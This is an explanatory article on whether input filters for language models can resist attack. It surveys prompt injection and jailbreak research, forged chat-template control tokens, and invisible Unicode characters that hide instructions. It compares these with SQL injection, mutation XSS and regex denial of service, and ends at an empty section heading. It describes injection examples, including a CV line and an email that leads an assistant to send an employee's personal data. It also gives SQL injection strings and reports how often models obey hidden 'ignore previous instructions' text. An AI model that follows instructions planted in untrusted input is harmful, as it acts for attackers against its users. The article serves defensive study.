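# Input filters that check text for natural language and for LLM control sequences, and whether they can resist attack

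## What the filter is asked to guarantee

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly producing a likely next piece. Companies use LLMs to build chat assistants, as well as agents that read web pages, open email and operate other software on a user's behalf. Much of the text these systems receive comes from strangers, some of whom write it to make the model misbehave. An input filter is a program that inspects, changes or rejects this untrusted text before it reaches the model being protected, called the target model.

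Many input filters try to detect malicious text. A narrower design passes only text that reads as coherent natural language and contains no sequence that the model, or the software serving it, treats as a command. This design is appealing because malice depends on intention and context, whereas the absence of control codes in ordinary prose seems like something a program could check, perhaps so well that no attacker could get past it. Whether a program can do this depends on how a chat model takes in text.

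### From a message to a row of numbers

A user sees a chat as a list of messages, each with an author, but the model receives "just a sequence of tokens", according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes. It can be a word, a piece of a word or a single character, and each token has its own number. A program called the tokenizer cuts a string into tokens. For example, " tokenization" becomes " token" and "ization" in Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's family of models. According to the same documentation, the vocabulary has 151,646 tokens, of which 151,643 stand for text and three are control tokens, which are reserved for marking structure, such as the start or end of a turn.

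A chat template is the fixed pattern that joins messages and control tokens into one sequence. Hugging Face shows that even two models descended from the same base model can have templates with different markers, and warns that a model performs drastically worse when given the wrong ones.

Suppose a user types "What is 2 + 2?" to gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's (2025) guide to the model's "harmony" format, the template writes a marker that opens a message, then the word "user", then a marker that separates this header from the content. The question comes next, then a marker that closes the message. The template then opens a new message and writes "assistant", so that the most likely continuation is a reply.

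The tokenizer turns all of this into numbers. The opening marker becomes 200006, the separator 200008 and the closing marker 200007. The question becomes ordinary tokens. In a sample from the same guide, where the model repeats the question before answering, "What" is 4827, " is" is 382, a space is 220, "2" is 17 and " +" is 659.

The model receives only the row of numbers. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and tool results last, but the model has to work out from the numbers which text is which. In the example, only the question's position between certain markers shows who wrote it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes more generally that a language model does not inherently distinguish between data and instructions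 and only predicts the next token.

The markers can also be counterfeit. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that the twelve visible characters of one Qwen3 marker can reach the model as a single reserved token or as six ordinary ones, depending on how the server runs its tokenizer.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the filter's reach

In a prompt injection, text from an attacker overrides the instructions of an application or its user, because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. A jailbreak is an attack on the model's safety training, meant to draw out content the model would otherwise refuse to produce.

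Damianakis and Psounis (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques, that prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, but neither contains the other. Someone who makes a translation tool write computer code breaks only the application's rules, which is injection without jailbreaking. Coaxing forbidden content from a model with no prior instructions is only jailbreaking, because there are no instructions to override.

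Sources disagree about who can carry out a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits the term to attacks by a third party, neither the user nor the AI, while Damianakis and Psounis also include users who attack the application directly. This makes little difference to how a filter checks text, because the characters are the same whoever wrote them. But third-party text can arrive through web pages, emails and tool results, so a filter needs to check those as well as the chat box.

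The filter targets three forms of attack. The first is an unreadable string, which an optimisation program finds by searching for characters that make a refusal unlikely. Such strings tend to have high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The second is a forged turn marker, and the third is a hidden character that the model receives but a human reviewer can't see. Attackers can also use a second language model to write prompts and revise them after reading the target's replies. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) contrasts these prompts, which look like ordinary conversation, with optimised strings.

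Damianakis and Psounis provide a rough measure of what share of attacks that leaves open. They sort injections by the part of the text the attacker alters, and one attack can fall into several classes. They labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition whose entrants tried to get past the live defences of a simulated email assistant. The last column below applies the filter's two requirements to their classes.

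| What the attacker alters | Benchmarks | Live defence | Within the filter's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself, such as a plain command | 99% | 99% | No |
| The apparent source (structural spoofing) | 35% | 76% | Forged control tokens only |
| Legibility (obfuscation) | 5% | 69% | Hidden characters, encoded text and meaningless strings, but not rewording or translation |
| The reason to comply (social engineering) | 29% | 67% | No |
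| The situation, such as a fictional world | 14% | 4% | No |
| The form of the response | 8% | 12% | No |

Spoofing and obfuscation are far more common where attackers face a working defence, but the figures do not show that a filter against both would stop most of those attackers. Both classes are broader than anything the filter tests, since spoofing includes dialogue invented in ordinary words and obfuscation includes simple paraphrase. The shares also count all attempts, whether or not they worked, and only about 2 percent of distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and one other competition succeeded. Nearly every template also contains a plain command, so an attacker whose forged marker fails can drop the marker and keep the command.

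### Four questions in one claim

The claim that a filter is "not itself attackable" can mean four different things, and showing that it is true in one sense does not show that it is true in the others.

1. Can input crash, stall or take over the filter's own code? A filter is software that handles hostile text all day. A buffer overflow, a flaw through which data spills into memory and runs as instructions, could hand an attacker the machine. A string that keeps a pattern matcher busy for minutes could halt the service. If the filter is itself a language model, a persuasive sentence may be enough to take it over.

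2. Can input make the filter give a wrong verdict on the property it checks? In this case the code runs as its authors intended and the answer is still wrong. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, searched for injections using the confidence scores of four detectors as feedback, and reached an attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended behaviour) above 90 percent against three of them and 71 percent against the fourth.

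3. Is text with that property safe for the target model? A program that passes only messages shorter than 200 characters could be flawless and protect nobody.

4. Can an attacker make the filter block other people's legitimate text? Someone who writes one forbidden sequence into a shared document might cause the filter to reject the whole document for every reader. Making the filter stricter makes this easier.

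Coherent, marker-free text can still carry a successful attack. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) put an instruction in plain words, with no marker, into material that five open models were processing. The injection succeeded 62.5 percent of the time on average, and 62.4 percent after the researchers made it impossible for any text to produce a control token.

Their system message only stated the task. Adding a sentence that told the model to treat the user's message as data cut the plain-text attack's success rate to 4.1 percent on one model and to zero on another, but had no effect on a third. The safety of text that passes the filter therefore depends heavily on the target model and its instructions, which the filter does not control.

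Real attacks already take this form. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT. It looks like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and asks the reader's AI assistant to send an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. It worked in 50 percent of tests with one particular user request. OpenAI adds that programs that screen inputs for injections do not usually catch such messages, because catching them means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A filter for coherence and control tokens would pass the email, because the text is coherent and contains no control tokens.

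### Exact and statistical checks

Whether an attacker can force a wrong verdict depends on the kind of check. An exact check gives the correct verdict for every possible input by construction. It passes a text *t* if and only if *t* belongs to *P*, the set of texts with the required property. Yang and colleagues state a guarantee of this strength for control tokens. They require that *E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every *t* an attacker could choose, where *E*(*t*) is the set of tokens that the tokenizer produces from *t* and *C* is the set of control tokens. They describe this as the one part of prompt injection that "admits a guarantee rather than a mitigation".

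Testing alone cannot establish such a guarantee, because there are too many possible inputs. Damianakis and Psounis count about 10²⁵⁰ sequences of fifty tokens for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The guarantee has to come from how the program works. For example, a program that compares each character of a text with a list of permitted characters, and rejects the text at the first one not on the list, covers every possible input.

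Coherence is poorly suited to this treatment because nobody has a rule that separates all coherent prose from everything else. It needs a statistical check, which computes a score *s*(*t*) and passes the text if the score is at or below a threshold *τ*. Such a check can block legitimate text (a false rejection) or pass text that the filter should have blocked (a false acceptance). Lowering *τ* produces more false rejections and fewer false acceptances.

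Engineers measure both error rates on a collection of sample texts, but an attacker does not draw from it at random and needs only one harmful text with *s*(*t*) ≤ *τ*. If each independent attempt has probability *p* of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a false acceptance rate of 1 percent and a hundred attempts, that chance is 63 percent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better.

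Exact checks can also produce false rejections. Hugging Face's guide prints the visible characters of the control tokens it explains, so a check for those characters would correctly detect them and still block a harmless tutorial. Whether the text is legitimate depends on what the reader wanted it for, which the check doesn't test.

### An attacker who has read the design

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the input to defeat it. Security engineers routinely assume such an attacker, a practice that Nasr and colleagues trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. They also assume the attacker has ample computing power, so they do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

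It is reasonable to assume that attackers know a filter's design, because designs are hard to hide. The publisher of an open model also publishes its chat template and control tokens, which is why Yang and colleagues don't count secrecy as a defence. A filter also reveals something about its design each time it accepts or refuses an attacker's test input. If the design leaks, its owner needs a new one, which is much harder than changing a leaked password.

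Keeping a defence secret also adds little protection. One defence in the study by Nasr and colleagues relied on a hidden prompt. Their attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of the defence. With that knowledge, the rate rose to 95 percent, because the attacker could write text that behaved differently under the hidden check. The same study broke twelve published defences, most of them at rates above 90 percent, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. The earlier evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose search methods not adapted to the defence.

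*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held used ordinary application code to check the model's replies, and it let out none of the planted secrets in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for simple code with a narrow job, but a leak in the output is much easier to specify than coherent language.

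Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender needs to keep only the key secret, and the key is easy to replace. A filter that applies fixed rules to text has no key. Any input that passes it once will pass again, so an attacker with a copy of the filter can test inputs privately until one passes.

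## What input sanitisation in older software teaches

If a filter's rules are fixed, an attacker can test texts against a private copy, and the filter has to withstand every one. Programmers have faced this problem for nearly thirty years, mostly when writing filters to protect databases and web pages. They found a solution for database queries that leaves the filter almost nothing to check, but they are still patching the filters for web pages.

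### One query and three defences

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into an ordinary field, such as a name box, and the database runs part of it as a command. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security, traces the flaw to programs that paste user input into the text of a command. Suppose a bank's website looks up balances this way and a customer types "tom". The database receives:

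```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'
```

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. An attacker types `tom' or '1'='1` instead, and the database receives:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats what follows as part of the command. Since '1'='1' is true for every row, the database returns every customer's balance.

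One defence is a deny list, which rejects input containing certain strings. A list that forbids "or" blocks a customer called Gordon and misses the many other ways to write a condition that is always true. Forbidding the quotation mark stops this attack, but it also blocks O'Brien and doesn't protect queries that compare numbers, which aren't enclosed in quotation marks.

Escaping keeps the special character and marks it as data. In SQL, two single quotation marks in a row inside a string stand for one, so the program doubles each one the user typed. O'Brien becomes `'O''Brien'`, and the database treats the attack as part of a name. This works as long as the escaping routine and the database use the same rules for where each character begins and ends.

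An escaping function and the program that reads its output can interpret the same text differently. In February 2025 the developers of PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, fixed a flaw of this kind in four escaping functions. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) lists versions 13 to 17 as affected. The functions handled invalid bytes differently from psql, the system's command-line tool, so escaped text could still break out of its string. Solar Designer (2025), in *CVE-2025-1094*, reproduces an account by Rapid7, the security company that found the flaw. Rapid7 was studying a hole in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that had been linked to an attack on the US Treasury. In every scenario Rapid7 tested, using that hole to run code on the machine also required the PostgreSQL flaw. OWASP strongly discourages escaping as the main defence.

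A parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, sends the command and the data separately. The program sends this command:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = $1
```

The program sends the customer's text in a separate field of the message. The database parses the command while `$1` is still an empty slot, which fixes the structure of the query, and only then compares the text with the stored names. If the attacker tries the same trick, the database searches for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds nobody. The text never passes through the command parser, so no character in it can end a string or start a command, and a customer named O'Brien can log in despite the apostrophe. PostgreSQL's *Command Execution Functions* explains that the programmer no longer needs to quote or escape the text.

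A parameter can stand only for a value. Table names, column names and sort directions are part of the command, so OWASP recommends mapping the user's choice to a fixed list of words in the program's code. Values must also actually be sent separately from the command. PDO, a PHP database library, can emulate parameters by writing the values into the command text before sending it. *A Novel Technique for SQL Injection in PDO's Prepared Statements* (hashkitten, 2025) describes an injection that worked even though the program used prepared statements and escaped everything correctly. According to the article, a single parsing mistake is enough to allow injection when parameters are emulated.

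### When the recipient gets something other than what the filter checked

A website that lets visitors use bold type or links can't treat all of their text as plain data. It has to accept some HTML, the markup language that browsers read, and it uses a program called a sanitiser to remove the dangerous parts. The main danger is cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's comment carries a script that runs in other visitors' browsers.

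DOMPurify is a popular HTML sanitiser with a sensible design. It parses the HTML into a tree of nested elements, deletes everything that is not on an allow list, and turns the cleaned tree back into text, which the browser then parses again (Bentkowski, 2020, *Mutation XSS via namespace confusion*).

This is safe only if the second parse produces the tree that DOMPurify checked, and the HTML standard warns that it may not. For example, HTML forbids a form inside another form, but a parser that follows the standard can still build one if the closing tags come in the wrong order. When that tree is written out as text, its tags are in the right order, so the next parser applies the rule and removes the inner form element but keeps its contents. Those contents then sit one level higher in the tree, where the browser may interpret them differently.

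Bentkowski used this shift to get a script past DOMPurify. Every element in the tree that DOMPurify examined was on its allow list, and the script was inert text. The script became executable only when the browser parsed the HTML a second time, which is why programmers call the attack mutation XSS. DOMPurify's maintainers released a fix, and then someone found another bypass with the same root cause. Bentkowski advised having DOMPurify return the tree itself, so that there is no second parse.

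The problem returned in another form in March 2026. GitHub's *DOMPurify is vulnerable to mutation-XSS via Re-Contextualization* (2026) describes a vulnerability in applications that wrap DOMPurify's output in an element whose contents browsers read by different rules. When the browser parses the combined HTML, harmless text inside an image description can turn into a working script. SonarSource's *mXSS Explained* describes a closely related mistake, "desanitization", in which an application edits the sanitiser's output and can undo its work with even a small change.

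Other HTML sanitisers have weaknesses like DOMPurify's. *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024) tested eleven sanitisers in five programming languages with automatically generated HTML that was hard to parse. Some of it got past nine of them because they parsed it differently from the browser. All eleven also removed harmless markup because they misread it.

A filter can also fail if another program decodes the text after the check, even when both programs use the same grammar. In web addresses, `%3C` stands for "<" and `%25` stands for "%". A filter that blocks "<" and decodes `%253C` once gets `%3C`, which contains no "<", and lets it through. If the next program decodes it again, the result is "<".

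Deleting a forbidden string can create a new copy of it. If a filter makes one pass through "DRDROPOP" and deletes "DROP", the remaining letters form "DROP". The filter could repeat the deletion until nothing changes, which must happen eventually because each deletion shortens the text. If it has several forbidden strings, it must search for all of them again after each deletion, since removing one can form another. Rejecting the text is simpler and avoids passing on an altered message that nobody wrote.

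All of these failures break the rule that a filter must check exactly what it passes on, in the form the recipient will use. A chat model receives a sequence of tokens. If a filter approves a string and the server then trims it, decodes it or joins it to other text before tokenising, the filter has not checked what the model receives.

### Recognise first, then act

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, argue that a program should treat its input as a formal language. A formal language is a set of strings, and a grammar is a finite set of rules that generates them. A recogniser is a program that decides whether a string belongs to the set. In this approach, called language-theoretic security or LangSec, the designer first writes a grammar for acceptable input, keeping the language simple enough for the recogniser to be exact. The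 program then recognises the whole input before any other code acts on it.

An exact recogniser accepts everything in the language, rejects everything else, and always finishes. How hard this is depends on the language. A finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory, can recognise any regular language, such as the set of all eight-digit numbers. It cannot check whether brackets balance if they can nest to any depth, because it would have to count without limit. Context-free languages allow such nesting, and their recognisers need a stack to track what is still open. Some other languages require a machine with the full power of a general-purpose computer, and that machine may never stop on some invalid inputs.

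Several tools against SQL injection modelled acceptable queries with finite-state machines, which are too weak to recognise balanced nesting. The makers of one tool said that in practice they had found no code that built queries with such nesting, but Sassaman and colleagues found four rules in PostgreSQL's grammar that need it. Other tools used a suitable kind of grammar, but for a different dialect of SQL from the database's own, and such a mismatch can hide an attack. In one 2006 flaw, a validator that expected single-byte characters could approve a string that PostgreSQL, using a multibyte encoding, read as ending early.

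Dejector, a tool Patterson helped develop in 2005, avoids both mistakes. It starts with PostgreSQL's own grammar and a set of known good queries, and removes every rule that those queries don't use. The remaining grammar accepts only queries with the same structure as the good ones. The drawback is that Dejector depends on one particular revision of the database's parser.

Some questions about parsers are undecidable, which means that no program can answer them correctly in every case. Sassaman and colleagues list these:

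- whether two context-free grammars generate the same language
- whether one context-free grammar generates only strings that another also generates
- whether a context-free grammar is ambiguous, so that some string has two possible structures
- whether an input is valid, when recognising the language takes the full power of a general-purpose computer

Checking one string against one context-free grammar is decidable, and so are the first two questions for regular languages. A designer can also prove the answer for a particular pair of grammars. But a filter's designer usually faces the second question, which is whether the program behind the filter safely handles everything the filter accepts.

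Sassaman and colleagues are sceptical of monitors that sit in front of a vulnerable program and imitate its parsing. Such a monitor replaces one undecidable question, about valid input, with another, about whether two programs behave alike. They call this "hardly an improvement in the long run".

A filter can avoid imitation by accepting a much smaller language. Some functions in the C programming language treat certain codes in a text as instructions to read or write memory. These codes form a regular language, and so does the set of texts without them, so an exact check is easy to write. By the same reasoning, texts that contain no string from a finite list of control strings form a regular language.

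In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) study filters on a language model's outputs. They prove that if the model can produce any finite string, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable. A finite list of banned phrases meets that condition, but a ban that depends on meaning, such as one on false statements or on programs that do harm when run, does not in general, and any filter for it will be wrong about infinitely many strings.

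The same reasoning applies to untrusted input, since an attacker can write any string. The theorem sets no minimum error rate for such filters in ordinary use, so it doesn't show that they are useless. It also doesn't settle whether an exact filter for coherent prose could exist.

### When the filter brings down the service

A filter that always gives the right answer can still take too long. On July 2, 2019, Cloudflare, a company that relays and screens traffic for many websites, lost 80 percent of its traffic in a 27-minute outage. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) traces the outage to one new rule for detecting XSS in the company's firewall, which used up the processors on every machine that handled web traffic. Cloudflare was not under attack, and the rule was in a test mode that blocked nothing, but the machines still had to run it.

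The rule was a regular expression, a compact pattern for matching text. Its troublesome part amounts to `.*.*=.*`, which means any characters, then any characters again, then an equals sign, then any characters. Cloudflare's matching program used backtracking, so it tried one possibility and went back to try the next if that failed. The first `.*` initially matches the whole text, leaving no equals sign to find, so the program shortens that match by one character and tries again. For each length of the first match, it tries every possible length of the second.

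Matching "x=x" takes 23 steps, and matching the same string with twenty x's after the equals sign takes 555. Graham-Cumming's counts fit the formula *k*² + 7*k* + 15, where *k* is the number of x's after the equals sign, so 10,000 of them would take about 100 million steps. A semicolon at the end of the pattern would have raised the count for twenty x's to 5,353. An attacker who finds such a pattern in a filter can deliberately stall it with a long message, an attack called regular-expression denial of service.

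The pattern describes a regular language, so backtracking was unnecessary. In 1968 Ken Thompson published a method that tracks every position the match could have reached in the pattern and updates them all with each new character. It reads each character once, so for a given pattern the time grows in proportion to the length of the text. After the outage Cloudflare planned to switch to a matching program with guaranteed running times. It also restored a limit on processor time that someone had removed by mistake a few weeks earlier, and checked all 3,868 of its firewall rules for similar patterns.

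A size limit keeps the total work small if it also applies after decoding, because a short encoded text can expand into a long one. Memory-safe programming languages prevent an oversized input from overwriting neighbouring memory. Running the filter as a separate process with few permissions limits the damage if someone takes it over. Sassaman and colleagues approvingly cite Daniel Bernstein's mail server qmail, which uses this kind of isolation and avoids parsing wherever possible.

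If a filter has a time limit, its designers must decide what the server does with a text when time runs out. If the server passes the text on unchecked, attackers can get past the filter by slowing it down, but if the server rejects the text, they can slow the filter down to block other people's text. Cloudflare's engineers ended the outage by switching off the firewall worldwide at 14:07, which left customers without its protection until 14:52. For a filter written in ordinary code, though, linear-time matching and a strict size limit should make timeouts rare.

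### Where the comparison with SQL breaks down

In 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future" (Malwarebytes, *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC*, 2025). In December 2025, David C argued on the agency's blog that the comparison was dangerous because it encourages people to expect a similar fix.

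Parameterised queries work because a database executes commands but only stores or compares values. A language model makes no such distinction, so any text that can influence its answer might also act as an instruction. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. Detecting injections, training models to prioritise instructions and marking text as data can all help, but they add a distinction the underlying technology lacks.

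David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its special permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises using ordinary code to limit what the system can do once it has read untrusted text. For example, a model processing a stranger's email should not have access to privileged tools. David C also warns against deny lists, since an attacker can rephrase a forbidden sentence in endless ways, and against products whose makers claim to "stop" prompt injection. If an application cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

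Part of the fix for SQL injection arguably does carry over. The tokenizer is an ordinary program, and a server can encode its own template separately from untrusted text so that the text never produces a control token. This closely resembles a parameterised query, but it protects only the control tokens. When Yang and colleagues stopped untrusted text from producing them, injections in plain words succeeded about as often as before. Their result supports David C's main point, because the model still has to interpret the untrusted text.

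In their work on LangSec, Sassaman and colleagues hold that a system cannot in practice be secure unless its valid inputs are simple to parse. An assistant that accepts any prose doesn't meet that condition. But not every application needs to accept prose from strangers. OWASP considers user input safe to add to a query once the program has converted it to a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. A delivery service that needs only an order number can accept only digits, so an attacker cannot write an instruction. An assistant that summarises email can't restrict its input this way, because it has to read prose.

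## Cleaning up the characters before checking them

Text that looks the same on screen can reach an email assistant as many different sequences of characters. A filter that searches for a forbidden string compares numeric character codes, so it misses any spelling its programmers did not anticipate. The filter therefore needs to convert the text to a canonical form, a single agreed spelling, before checking it.

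### One text, many encodings

The Unicode standard gives each character a number, called a code point. Latin "a" is U+0061 and Cyrillic "а" is U+0430. By 2021, Unicode defined more than 143,000 characters across 154 scripts, according to Slashdot's *'Trojan Source' Bug Threatens the Security of All Code*. Some look alike and some are invisible, mostly because a writing system or an older encoding needs them.

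| Characters | Example | Legitimate purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Composed and decomposed letters | "é" as one code point, or as "e" plus an accent | Matching older encodings, and putting accents on any letter |
| Full-width forms | "Ａ" next to "A" | Aligning Latin letters with Chinese or Japanese text |
| Look-alike letters | Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" | Writing different languages |
| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner | Invisible | Controlling whether neighbouring letters or emoji join |
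| Tags block | Invisible copies of the basic English characters | Once marked a text's language, now spell region codes inside a few flag emoji |
| Variation selectors | 256 invisible characters | Choosing a version of the preceding character, such as a plain or coloured check mark |
| Direction marks | Invisible | Ordering text that mixes Arabic or Hebrew with English |

A tokenizer turns invisible characters into tokens like any others. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used such characters to get harmful answers from four open models on 80 to 100 percent of test questions, without visibly changing the questions.

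### The order of the steps

A filter can handle all of these characters in five steps:

1. Decode the text once.
2. Reject it if any bytes are invalid.
3. Apply a Unicode normalisation form, which replaces equivalent spellings with one of them.
4. Compare every code point with an allow list.
5. Run the remaining checks, and pass on exactly the text that they examined.

The second step closes some old loopholes. UTF-8, the usual encoding, stores each code point as one to four bytes. Some decoders once accepted longer byte sequences than a code point needed. UnicodeFYI's *Unicode normalization attack* lists these sequences among the ways to get past a firewall that inspects raw bytes.

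Invalid text can also defeat a filter that deletes characters. The programming language Java stores each code point above U+FFFF as a pair of units called surrogates. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business AWS, examines a common Java function that deletes Tags in one pass. Deleting a Tag that sits between the two halves of another joins those halves into a new Tag, as with "DRDROPOP". AWS's corrected function repeats the deletion until nothing changes and also deletes unpaired surrogates. However, it tests only the last 16 bits of each code point for surrogates, so it also deletes more than 2,000 rare Chinese characters. Rejecting unpaired surrogates at the second step makes the repetition unnecessary.

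The third step, normalisation, has to come before the checks. Suppose an application reserves the word ADMIN for its operator's notes, and the filter rejects any message that contains it. An attacker writes ＡＤＭＩＮ in full-width letters, which have different code points. If the filter checks first, it finds no match and passes the message. A later program then normalises the letters to ordinary ones, and the model receives ADMIN. Normalising first lets the filter find the word and reject the message. Some tokenizers normalise text themselves, so the attack can work even if the application's programmers never add a normalisation step.

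Normalised text can also stop being normalised. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, warns in *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) that joining two normalised strings may not produce another. If one string ends in "a" and the next begins with a circumflex accent, the normalised result may be the single character "â". Deleting an invisible character between a letter and an accent has the same effect. A filter that deletes characters at the fourth step therefore has to normalise the text again, whereas one that rejects the text does not.

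### What normalisation changes

Unicode's four normalisation forms all split characters into their parts and put any accents in a fixed order. NFC and NFKC then recombine the parts where possible, while NFD and NFKD leave them separate. The forms with a K also replace some characters, such as full-width letters and superscripts, with others that are only loosely equivalent.

| Input | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
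|---|---|---|---|---|
| é | e + accent | é | e + accent | é |
| Ohm sign | Greek omega | Greek omega | Greek omega | Greek omega |
| Full-width Ａ | Ａ | Ａ | A | A |
| 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 25 | 25 |
| Cyrillic а | а | а | а | а |
| Tags, joiners, variation selectors | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

UnicodeFYI recommends applying NFKC to all user input before any security check. That works for usernames but can change the meaning of prose. For example, 2⁵ becomes 25 and "1¼ cups" becomes "11/4 cups". The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

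A filter for prose can avoid this damage by converting the message to NFC and making a temporary NFKC copy. It searches both versions for forbidden strings, rejects the message if either contains one, and otherwise passes on the NFC version. The filter still checks exactly what it passes on, and searching the copy also catches forbidden strings that would appear if a later program applied NFKC.

The allow list should exclude any code point that is unassigned in the filter's version of Unicode. Since version 4.1, the Unicode Consortium has guaranteed that assigned characters will normalise the same way in every later version, but the guarantee doesn't cover characters that an older program doesn't recognise.

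### Look-alike letters

No normalisation form turns Cyrillic "а" into Latin "a", because they are different letters and merging them would corrupt ordinary Russian. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) recommends comparing strings instead of changing them. A program computes a "skeleton" for each string by putting the characters in display order, decomposing them, dropping those that are normally invisible, and replacing each remaining character with the one that represents its group of look-alikes. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match, as they do for "paypal" and a version with a Cyrillic "а".

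In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo reports that the list of replacements covers about 6,565 characters and disagrees with NFKC on 31 of them. One is the old long s, "ſ", which looks like an "f" but stands for an "s". The skeleton is also unsuitable as model input because it changes the digit 1 to a lower-case "l". The Unicode Consortium says that programs should use skeletons only for comparison. A filter can compute each word's skeleton, compare it with the skeletons of a few protected words, and then discard it.

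The standard also describes a test for mixed scripts. Each character belongs to one or more scripts, and a string is mixed if its characters have no script in common. Digits and most punctuation count as belonging to every script, and the scripts of Japanese count as one writing system. The test catches "paypal" with one Cyrillic letter, but not "ѕсоре" written entirely in Cyrillic. It also misses "C𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾", in which every letter after the first is a mathematical symbol, because those symbols count as belonging to every script. NFKC turns them into ordinary letters.

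The Unicode Consortium designed these tests mainly for identifiers, such as domain names and usernames. Prose often mixes scripts, for example when a Russian article mentions Windows, so testing the whole text at once would wrongly reject it. Testing each word separately avoids this, but still rejects names such as "Toys-Я-Us". Whether two letters look alike also depends on the font and the reader, so a filter cannot detect every look-alike. This matters less for control strings, because a tokenizer compares exact code points and does not recognize a marker with a Cyrillic letter swapped in.

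### Whether models follow instructions that people cannot see

Unlike look-alike letters, invisible characters can hide a whole instruction from a human reviewer, but this is dangerous only if the model can read the instruction and acts on it. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested whether models do so, using 30 trivia questions. Each question had a correct answer and contained a hidden instruction to give a different one. One encoding used eight zero-width characters for each letter of the instruction, and the other used one Unicode Tag character per letter.

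Graves gave the models no hint, a note that certain code points held a hidden instruction, or the full decoding rules. A fourth condition gave the full rules and worded the hidden text as an attack that told the model to ignore its previous instructions. Graves tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 outputs. The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer.

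| Model | Without tools | With tools | Zero-width encoding | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The last two columns combine runs with and without tools. Tools made a large difference because a model could write a short program to decode the characters instead of recognising them itself. With tools and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70 percent of zero-width instructions and almost no Tags instructions, while Claude Opus 4 followed every Tags instruction. Graves suggests that the models may differ in this way because of their tokenizers or training data, but did not test either possibility.

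Wording the hidden text as an attack lowered compliance for Opus, from 32.0 to 23.9 percent, and for GPT-5.2, from 11.8 to 6.1 percent. It raised compliance for Sonnet, from 43.7 to 59.6 percent. Training against obvious injection phrases might explain the drops, but it evidently did not protect every model.

These rates overstate the danger of an ordinary email with hidden text. Three of the four conditions included a hint in the system prompt, which an attacker who controls only the email normally cannot edit. When there was no hint, models complied at most 1.1 percent of the time without tools and at most 11 percent with them. Graves therefore takes the hinted results to measure what models can decode and the unhinted results to measure what they do spontaneously. Hints are more realistic in systems where an attacker can write the description of a tool or plugin.

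Graves also notes that the study covered only two companies and no open models, that it did not test conversations with several turns, and that the automatic grading may have missed some compliant answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. But a filter that removes the hidden characters works regardless of how well a model can decode them. Graves calls filtering at the tokenizer the most robust defence because the model then never receives the hidden text.

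### How providers treat invisible characters

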